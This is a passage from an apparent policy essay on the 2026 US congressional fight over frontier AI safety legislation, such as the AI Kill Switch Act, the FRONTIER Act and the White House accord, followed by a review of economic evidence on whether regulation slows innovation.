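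On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

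He was making several arguments at once. A safety rule has no benefit if the danger is a hoax, and a new rule is unnecessary if existing powers are enough, even if the danger is real. Only the remark about bankruptcy uses the threat-to-innovation frame, and it contradicts David Sacks's version, in which the big laboratories want regulation because they would profit from it.

Trump was also defending the companies from rules their own leaders had asked for. Lobbying does not easily explain this, unless the companies were privately asking for something else. Lindblom's idea of structural power explains it better, because a president who fears a market crash has a reason to resist the rules even if no company asks him to. AI-related shares fell around the world on the day of Trump's posts, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026),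 and WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that he sees the industry as driving the American stock market. But Trump had opposed such rules since before he returned to office, so the fall in shares cannot have been his only reason.

House Speaker Mike Johnson used the argument about China. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but "we cannot have a moratorium" because America would lose its edge. Of the proposals in the table, only Sanders and Casar's includes a general pause. Johnson didn't explain in his answer what would be wrong with an audit or an incident report, though he also said that the companies could regulate themselves.

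Other Republican leaders gave different reasons for the lack of a vote. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, cited limited time and other priorities. Cruz said the question was whether the parties could agree. Senator Thom Tillis rejected Trump's talk of a hoax but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first. Republican senators held their regular policy lunch the day after Trump's posts, and several said they hadn't discussed AI regulation in any depth. These accounts fit a crowded calendar and a lack of agreement at least as well as they fit the innovation argument, though leaders don't always give their real reasons.

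### Critics of the kill switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the fullest case against the AI Kill Switch Act. He said that OpenAI's agents had done what they were told, so the incident did not show that a government shutdown power was the right remedy. He warned that American law doesn't bind Chinese developers and could put American ones at a disadvantage. Reason magazine supports this with the example of drones, where the United States required years of approvals and China came to dominate the market.

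The drone comparison fits the AI Kill Switch Act poorly because the bill would not make developers wait for permission to release a model. It would require them to keep the ability to slow or stop a system, report serious incidents within 15 days and obey an emergency order. Until there is an emergency, their main expense would be building and maintaining the switch. China may also lead in drones for other reasons, such as cheaper manufacturing.

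Thierer's other objections are more specific to this bill and don't depend on it slowing innovation. He thought companies might do the legal minimum and stop "competing on safety", a worry that someone who cares only about safety could share. He also thought a government with a switch over an information system could use it to restrict speech, which could concern people with no interest in AI's commercial success.

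The fines offer critics a more concrete complaint. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A system at that lower limit brings in about $1.4 million a day:

$500 million / 365 ≈ $1.37 million

The ordinary penalty can reach $2 million a day, rising to as much as $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company unsure whether its switch met the government's standard might delay a product rather than risk a fine larger than the product's revenue. A clearer standard would reduce that risk without removing the switch.

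On 16 September Senator John Kennedy tried to pass his own version, which would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected because he thought the requirement was too open-ended. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He offered a bipartisan study committee instead, but Kennedy turned it down because another study could mean more delay.

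Cobb and Ross would call Paul's offer a way to placate the sponsor, though it may also have been sincere. Redrafting the bill could fix Paul's complaint about prescription software, for instance by adding the cost and revenue limits in Lieu's bill. The episode doesn't show that the innovation argument stopped a law, because Kennedy could still pursue the bill through the ordinary procedure and the House was about to leave for the elections. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy had chosen the shortcut because he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably until the new Congress met.

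### From no rules to some rules

During these months, the innovation argument may have shifted from ruling out safety rules altogether to limiting which ones were acceptable. The best evidence is the shutdown switch. In 2024 critics of California's SB 1047 attacked its shutdown requirement as a threat to research and open models, and the later state laws dropped it. But on 8 October 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a kill switch while on stage with Lieu.

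Guthrie made the argument about China in the same conversation. "China's not going to stop," he said in MeriTalk's account, and he opposed a moratorium but also opposed doing nothing. Lieu agreed that slowing AI was not an option, and defended his bill on the grounds that it would not dictate how companies build their models. Other participants drew the line in different places:

| Speaker | Rules out | Would accept |
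|---|---|---|
| Trump | New restrictions on American AI companies | Existing powers and self-policing |
| Johnson | A moratorium | Self-regulation |
| Thune | Rules that harm America's position in the race | Guardrails around the most consequential threats |
| Guthrie | A moratorium, and also inaction | A kill switch and rules on specific risks such as bioterrorism |
| Lieu | A slowdown | A kill switch, testing, audits and disclosure |

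Sponsors of safety bills now also use the language of innovation. Obernolte presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Kennedy wanted to balance innovation and public safety, and a spokeswoman for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer promised rules that would keep America "at the forefront of innovation", according to WFTV.

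Lieu and Guthrie seem to judge proposals by whether they slow development in ordinary times. By that standard, a shutdown switch is acceptable because it does little until something goes wrong, but a pause is not, because its purpose is to slow development. Testing before release is harder to classify because it might take a day or three months, and much of the Senate dispute was about such testing. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models, and negotiators were still arguing over how much power the government should have to block a release.

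But legislators may like the kill switch for other reasons. It is easy to explain to voters and sounds like the obvious answer to an escaped agent. Guthrie had no record of opposing such a switch, so there is no evidence that he changed his mind. The critics of SB 1047 were mostly other people, and some of them objected to a state making the rule.

People who worried about innovation were already willing to accept some safety rules before the summer of 2026, so the claim about the earlier period is also too strong. Thune sponsored AI accountability legislation in 2023, the administration's 2025 Action Plan retained testing for weapons risks, and Obernolte published his draft before the attack. The summer of 2026 seems to have made that position more common and explicit, and to have added a shutdown power to the rules that Republicans would defend in public.

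Cruz's record comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of one person. In 2025 he tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws without offering a federal safety standard. In September 2026 he was negotiating over a duty of care for catastrophic risks, and after the elections he said he hoped the parties could find common ground on those risks. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that the draft under negotiation would also have blocked states from enforcing their own laws on some of them. Cruz may have come to take the danger more seriously, or he may have decided that he had to accept a federal standard to get the pre-emption he had wanted all along.

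Trump and Johnson still used the innovation argument against federal rules in general. Accepting a guardrail in an interview also doesn't commit a legislator to voting for it. Nearly everybody can support a rule that costs nothing, so that support will be tested when Guthrie or Thune has to vote on a bill with a known cost.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after he called the danger a hoax, Trump signed an AI accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. WPXI describes the accord as voluntary. It deals largely with steps such as internal and external safety audits, and it leaves room for later regulation.

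The FRONTIER Act would also bring in outside auditors, so the two sides were no longer far apart on outside checks of the companies' work, but they differed on whether anyone could punish a company that refused an audit. Under the Act, the government could impose civil or criminal penalties, and the commerce secretary could restrict the company's work if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

That difference matters because, in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, it took a penalty to make both companies pause. A voluntary accord might embarrass a company that breaks it, especially if an auditor could publish its findings, but it contains nothing like a fine. Johnson and Trump can therefore hold both that the companies should police themselves and that America must stay ahead, and a company that finds these aims in conflict can choose to stay ahead.

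The accord could have kept legislation off the agenda by making it look unnecessary, or helped legislation by getting six companies used to audits. It did not stop Congress from discussing bills, and Guthrie and Lieu were still asking for one nine days later.

### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

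This is evidence that AI was no longer a quiet issue in Culpepper's sense. It is weaker evidence of a mandate for rules on catastrophic risk, because the question combined AI with data centers. The law firm WilmerHale says in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) that many factors drove the result and that candidates campaigned on AI by talking about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters angry about their electricity bills may have no view on whether the government should test AI models.

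The clearest effect so far is on the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Some safety advocates and Democrats had disliked that kind of clause since June, but it survived the attack and the alarm of September. On 19 November, sixteen days after the elections, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. With a Democratic majority coming, she needed fewer Republican votes in the House. Control of the House seems to have changed the bill more than the attack did, as a partisan explanation would predict.

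The industry also adapted its case. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, agreed on a panel in December that AI needs more oversight. He objected to inconsistent state rules, which he said would be hardest on small businesses and could lead some services to leave a state. In 2025, opponents made much the same complaint about state laws, but they can no longer expect Congress to settle it by passing pre-emption alone.

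Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. If every member votes, overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. They would normally need four Republican senators just to end debate. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* that the veto favors a light law that deals with the main concerns "without sacrificing AI innovation".

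Whether he is right depends on how Trump, like the chair in the gatekeeping example, compares the likely result with current law. If Trump wants slightly more regulation, he would sign a mild bill. If he thinks current law is right, he would veto even a mild bill unless it gave him something else he wanted, such as limits on state laws (pre-emption). His statements in September suggest he is satisfied with current law. That would make pre-emption the most valuable thing Democrats could trade, and Trahan's outline gives most of it away.

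In early December Congress had still not agreed which proposals to put into a law, whether to override the states, or whether to create a new committee. Lieu wanted the AI Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ends on 3 January. He will then join the Democratic leadership that sets the House's agenda. Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, helps lead the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new group of more than two dozen House members.

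### What caused the change

At least four things happened in quick succession:

| Possible cause | When | What it could explain | What it cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack | Disclosed on 21 July | The timing of the AI Kill Switch Act and the subject of the Stop Rogue AI Act | The 2025 testing bill and the June draft |
| Warnings from employees who resigned | Especially early September | The alarm in Congress that month | The bills of July |
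| Companies' own calls for rules | June, then more strongly from 12 September | The September debate and perhaps the accord | The 2025 testing bill |
| The election calendar | Before 3 November | Why neither chamber passed a law that autumn | Why legislators proposed so many rules |

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in the week before Amodei's essay, saying that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reuters links the growing concern in Washington to his departure, while CNA mentions both the agents' attacks and the researchers' warnings. The attack came nearly two months before the September debate, but Congress is usually in recess for much of that time, which could explain some of the delay.

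The causes also influenced one another. Amodei gave the attack as one reason for changing his mind, so part of his essay's effect was an indirect effect of the attack. Subtracting the essay's influence would therefore understate the attack's importance, but crediting the attack with everything that followed would overstate it, because Amodei had other reasons and had asked for mandatory testing before the attack.

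The House planned to meet for only one week between early September and the elections, which left almost no time to pass anything. But an approaching election gives members a reason to announce bills on whatever worries voters. We would expect more announcements and no new law from the calendar alone, even if nobody had called the bills a threat to innovation.

More safety bills appeared after July than before, but it is hard to tell how many resulted from the attacks, because no one can observe what Congress would have done without them. The number of bills was already growing. When Obernolte and Trahan published their June draft, Roll Call described it as joining the "growing ranks" of AI frameworks on Capitol Hill. Models were also becoming more capable, which might have led to many of the same bills a few months later even without the attacks.

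A fairer test would compare bills on dangers that the attack made vivid with AI bills on other subjects. Suppose that members introduced 4 bills about uncontrolled AI in the six months before the attack and 12 in the six months after, while bills about AI and hiring rose from 10 to 15. Hiring bills grew by half, so bills about uncontrolled AI might have reached 6 without the attack, and the attack would account for about six more. This would understate the attack's effect if alarm about rogue agents also led members to introduce more hiring bills.

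Less had changed in committee by late November 2026. Obernolte's bill to protect AI whistleblowers, introduced in May 2025, had not had a markup, the session where committee members amend and vote on a bill. The AI Kill Switch Act was also still waiting in committee. Two bills are far too few for a conclusion, but they suggest that the attack made safety rules easier to propose and defend in public without yet making them easier to pass.

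## Whether safety rules do slow innovation

Congress passed none of the AI safety bills described above in 2026, and it may have been right not to. Legislators are right to drop a rule that would cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a testing rule would lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. It would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, so it would be worth having at a cost of $50 million a year but not at $200 million. The rule slows innovation somewhat in either case, so opponents who show only that it does so haven't shown that it should be dropped. They also have to show how much it slows innovation.

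Most AI safety laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. The best evidence that regulation slows innovation comes from labor law, privacy law and drug approval.

### French firms that stay below 50 employees

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees has to create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen reasoned that a firm just below that size has less reason to innovate, because a successful invention might bring it to 50 employees. They found that the share of innovative firms drops sharply just below the threshold.

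Those firms might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the economists also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms generally innovated more, but those just under the threshold increased their innovation much less.

Aghion and his colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%. This lowers annual growth only slightly:

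1.7% × (1 − 0.057) ≈ 1.6%

But the lost growth accumulates, and they estimate that the total loss is equivalent to at least 2.2% of consumption. These figures depend much more on the model than the comparisons between firms do.

The economists found the harm only in incremental patents. A firm that is going to pass 50 employees anyway seems to prefer a big invention that takes it well beyond that number. An earlier comparison of countries by Griffith and Macartney found the opposite, that job protection reduced radical innovation and did not affect incremental innovation. The French study is good evidence that a size threshold can discourage innovation, but economists disagree about which kind is reduced.

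An AI law with a threshold, such as SB 1047's $100 million in training costs, could have a similar effect on a company whose next model would fall just above it. The threshold should matter less to the leading developers, because a laboratory that keeps its models small gives up competing for the lead, while a French firm can stay at 49 employees and remain profitable.

### Apps that left the store

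The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

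The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. This suggests that the law prevented successful apps as well as unwanted ones, whose loss would do little harm. If developers could predict success, the higher cost of launching an app would have deterred only those with poor prospects. The researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the benefit they got from apps, but did not put a value on the privacy that people gained.

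Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. Google announced minimum technical standards in December 2017, then carried out its first big purge of outdated apps in ten years. The number of apps began to fall in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, and more than 116,000 disappeared in a single day. There was no comparable drop in Apple's store. The figure of a third is therefore a poor measure of the GDPR's effect.

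The evidence for a fall in new apps is stronger, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry also halved on Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. But the GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, so the researchers had almost no unaffected apps to compare with. Entry was also falling before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were preparing for it or because the app market was slowing down anyway.

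The same researchers surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey missed developers who had given up, so it probably understates the losses. The results still support the view that the GDPR deprived Europe of some apps, though perhaps far fewer than the headline figures suggest.

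### American drugs after 1962

David Sacks's warning about "an FDA for AI" refers to the kind of rule that economists have criticized the longest. Before 1962, an American drug company had to show that a new drug was safe. The 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments also required proof that the drug worked, and removed the time limit on the FDA's decision.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose formulas nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using earlier data on prescriptions and spending on doctors, he estimated that about 41 a year would have appeared without the 1962 drug amendments, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

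He then compared the value of the missing drugs with what patients saved by buying fewer useless ones. The net loss was like a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases, or $250 million to $500 million a year at 1970 levels of spending.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas pointed out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the shortfall could include the effects of anything Peltzman had left out of his formula. Scientists might already have made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, might have made doctors and companies more cautious regardless of the law. They proposed comparing the US with Britain, which had a similar drug industry and the same scientific knowledge but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971.

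New drugs became rarer in Britain too, which suggests that the American law was not the only cause. But the United States fell behind. Peltzman reports that it introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, so its output fell relative to Britain's by

1 − 0.52 / 1.13 ≈ 54%

His own formula implies a 66% fall for those later years. The British comparison may understate the law's effect, because companies that developed drugs for both markets also had to consider the American rules. Even allowing for other causes, the amendments probably prevented or delayed many new drugs.

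Peltzman studied the requirement to prove that drugs work and left their safety to a separate study, so his finding is not about safety testing. Eguiluz and colleagues cite the 1962 amendments on the other side of the debate, as a reform that followed thalidomide and laid the foundation for modern drug safety. But the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the older safety law, although some doctors received it for trials. The episode is therefore better evidence for checking safety before sale, which the United States already did, than for what Congress added in 1962.

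More innovation is also not always better for the public. The abstract of *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study, reports that easier approval of generic drugs after 2017 discouraged innovation, but that consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost from reduced innovation. It also reports that faster vaccine approval in 2020 had enormous net benefits, which shows how much harm slow approval can do when people urgently need a product.

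### The case for not asking permission

Adam Thierer, who criticized the AI Kill Switch Act, had already argued in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show serious harm. In his view, courts, competition and people's ability to adapt can deal with most problems as they appear. He also argues that when regulators ban a technology because of an imagined worst case, they prevent benefits that nobody foresaw, and voters never learn about the benefits they missed.

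The studies of apps and drugs matter partly because they try to count things that never came to exist. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who favor light regulation point to the 1990s, when American policy protected the internet from regulation and online commerce grew rapidly. People who favor precaution blame the same freedom for social media's effects on mental health and democracy.

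Thierer's argument depends on people being able to learn from mistakes. Peltzman found some evidence that they do. Sixteen drugs from before 1962 that experts later judged ineffective or poor value lost an average of 12.9% of their market share each year, apparently because doctors and patients noticed their shortcomings. A company whose model helped someone start an epidemic would also learn from it, but only after people had been harmed. Thierer accepts that precaution can make sense when a harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. He therefore disagrees with supporters of AI safety rules largely about how likely such a harm is and how much evidence the government should need before it acts.

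### Rules that redirect research

Michael Porter, a Harvard economist, and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to find improvements that partly or fully repay the cost of compliance. The weak version of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, is that regulation encourages some innovation. The strong version is that companies end up more competitive than they would have been without the rule.

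The weak version has more support. In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that American industries spent more on research after their pollution-control costs rose, but found little sign that they obtained more patents. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules can encourage cleaner technologies and generally have small effects on competitiveness. This suggests that such rules are not very costly, but it falls well short of showing that they pay for themselves.

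The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. As an example, it credits California's electric car mandate with helping to create Tesla. If this is right, the rule encouraged innovation, but much of the gain went to a new company rather than to the established carmakers that had to comply.

An AI testing law might create demand for better ways to test and monitor models. But total innovation could still fall if researchers left more productive work to do this. A legislator who thinks companies spend too little on safety may want researchers to make that move anyway.

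### Why Europe fell behind

Opponents of AI rules often point to Europe, which regulates technology heavily and has few leading technology companies. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argued in 2024 that other causes matter much more. Abiri summarizes these causes as fragmented and shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policies and inflexible labor markets. Bradford accepts that digital rules impose real costs, especially on smaller firms.

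Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant when the GDPR took effect in 2018, so the GDPR can't explain why Europe failed to produce comparable companies. It could still have made it harder for European companies to catch up.

But several of Bradford's other causes, such as inflexible labor law, are themselves regulations. The French rules on companies with 50 employees are one example, and Aghion and colleagues found that they reduce innovation. Her argument is therefore a good answer to people who blame Europe's privacy and competition rules, but not to the broader claim that regulation slows innovation. It suggests that a country could keep its AI safety rules and gain more by making it easier for investors to fund start-ups and for foreign engineers to move there.

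### Does safety oversight cause heavy drag?

Abiri calls the belief that safety oversight slows AI development too much to be affordable the "low drag assumption". He concludes that how governments regulate "matters far more than whether we regulate". The conclusion is plausible, but some of his evidence supports only part of it:

- **Financial sandboxes.** Britain's financial regulator lets some firms test products under supervision. Abiri reports that this cut authorization time by 40% compared with the usual process, and that participants raised 15% more funding. This shows that a helpful regulator is better than a slow one. It does not compare regulation with having none.
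- **Investor surveys.** He cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth, and presents it as early evidence about AI regulation. But the survey concerned digital assets, not AI.
- **Drug reviews.** The FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and made other reforms. A well-funded regulator can evidently work faster, but the 26.6 months also show what can happen before the reforms arrive.
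- **Chinese approval.** China has required security assessments of generative AI since 2023, which undermines the claim that only Americans would be slowed by regulation. But Abiri also reports that an assessment held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months, exactly the kind of delay that critics fear. Later models often cleared the process within weeks.

He also accepts that bad rules can do serious damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. His evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that every safety rule seriously slows development, but it can't show that a particular AI rule wouldn't.

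### Where the €31 billion came from

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank often critical of technology regulation, estimated that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The estimate drew on a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels research institute, led for the European Commission. That study estimated that compliance could add about 17% to the cost of an AI system.

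The Center treated the 17% figure as an "overhead on all AI spending", a phrase Abiri quotes. Researchers at CEPS replied that the Center had misused their figure. It applied only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the Commission expected these to make up 5 to 15% of all AI systems. It was also an upper limit, for companies that were not already doing any of the required work.

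If €31 billion is 17% of all AI spending, total spending over the five years would be about €182 billion. Changing the share of spending that the rule covers produces most of the gap:

| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Cost at 17% |
|---|---|
| 100%, as the Center assumed | €31 billion |
| 15% | €4.6 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion |
| 5% | €1.5 billion |

If companies already did half of the required work for their own reasons, each of these costs would also fall by about half.

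CEPS was right about what its own number meant, but the Commission's estimate of the share of systems that would be high-risk was also a forecast. The appliedAI Institute, a German organization that helps companies adopt AI, later classified 106 business systems. It judged 18% to be high-risk and could not classify another 40%. If companies treated all the unclear ones as high-risk to be safe, the rule would cover 58% of systems and cost about €18 billion at the same spending per system. Unclear definitions can therefore make a rule much more expensive than lawmakers intended.

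Nobody can yet test either side's claims against experience, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027. The dispute also has little bearing on catastrophic risk, since the 2021 proposal had no separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

### What frontier-AI laws cost

There is much less evidence on the compliance costs of laws for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used several leading language models to estimate how many hours of work an early version of the RAISE Act would require in the first year. The estimates ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours.

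Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and legislators later changed the bill, but the guesses give a sense of scale. At $200 an hour, 2,800 hours would cost $560,000, or about 0.6% of the cost of a model that took $100 million to train. The true figure could be several times higher without having much effect on a company training such a model. It could also be lower, because the leading developers published safety plans before the law required them to.

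Delaying a release could cost a developer far more than paperwork. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a 60-day delay would postpone $600 million in revenue, about a thousand times the cost of those 2,800 hours. The company would not lose all of it, because some customers would buy later, but a competitor might win the others. The argument that safety rules slow innovation is therefore much stronger against a long approval process than against a law that requires developers to publish a plan and report accidents.

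### How far the evidence carries over

The studies of apps, drugs and French firms bear on some AI rules much more closely than others:

| Proposed rule | Closest evidence | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans and report incidents | Estimates for the RAISE Act | The cost looks small for the largest developers, but the evidence is weak |
| Duties on all firms that use AI in hiring or lending | The GDPR | Fairly well, because many small firms would have to comply |
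| Government approval before release | The 1962 drug amendments | Partly, depending on the length of the wait and the clarity of the test |
| Duties above a size threshold | French labor law | Better for companies approaching the line than for the leaders |
| A general pause | No study needed | It slows development by design |

The GDPR is a poor guide to how safety duties on a few large companies would affect innovation, because a compliance cost that would shut down a small app hardly matters to a company with a $100 million model. The main risk to innovation is that such duties discourage the next company from trying to join the leaders.

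Drug approval is closer to a licensing system for AI, since both make a company wait for an official's decision. But a clinical trial has to follow patients for months or years, while many tests of a model take days or weeks. Showing that a model cannot help build a biological weapon is also a narrower requirement than proving that a drug works. AI licensing could become as slow as drug approval if the law required developers to prove that a model was safe in general, because nobody knows how to do that.

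These studies also measure lost innovation much better than the benefits of regulation. Janßen and her colleagues did not estimate the value of privacy, and Aghion's team did not estimate what French workers gain from works councils. Even if legislators knew exactly how much an AI rule slows innovation, they would still have to judge how much harm it prevents, and for catastrophic risks they have no past cases to base an estimate on.

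A regulator's mistakes are also more serious in AI because there are few leading developers. If an official wrongly holds up one app, people can choose from millions of others, but an understaffed office that had to approve every frontier model could delay most of the field at once.
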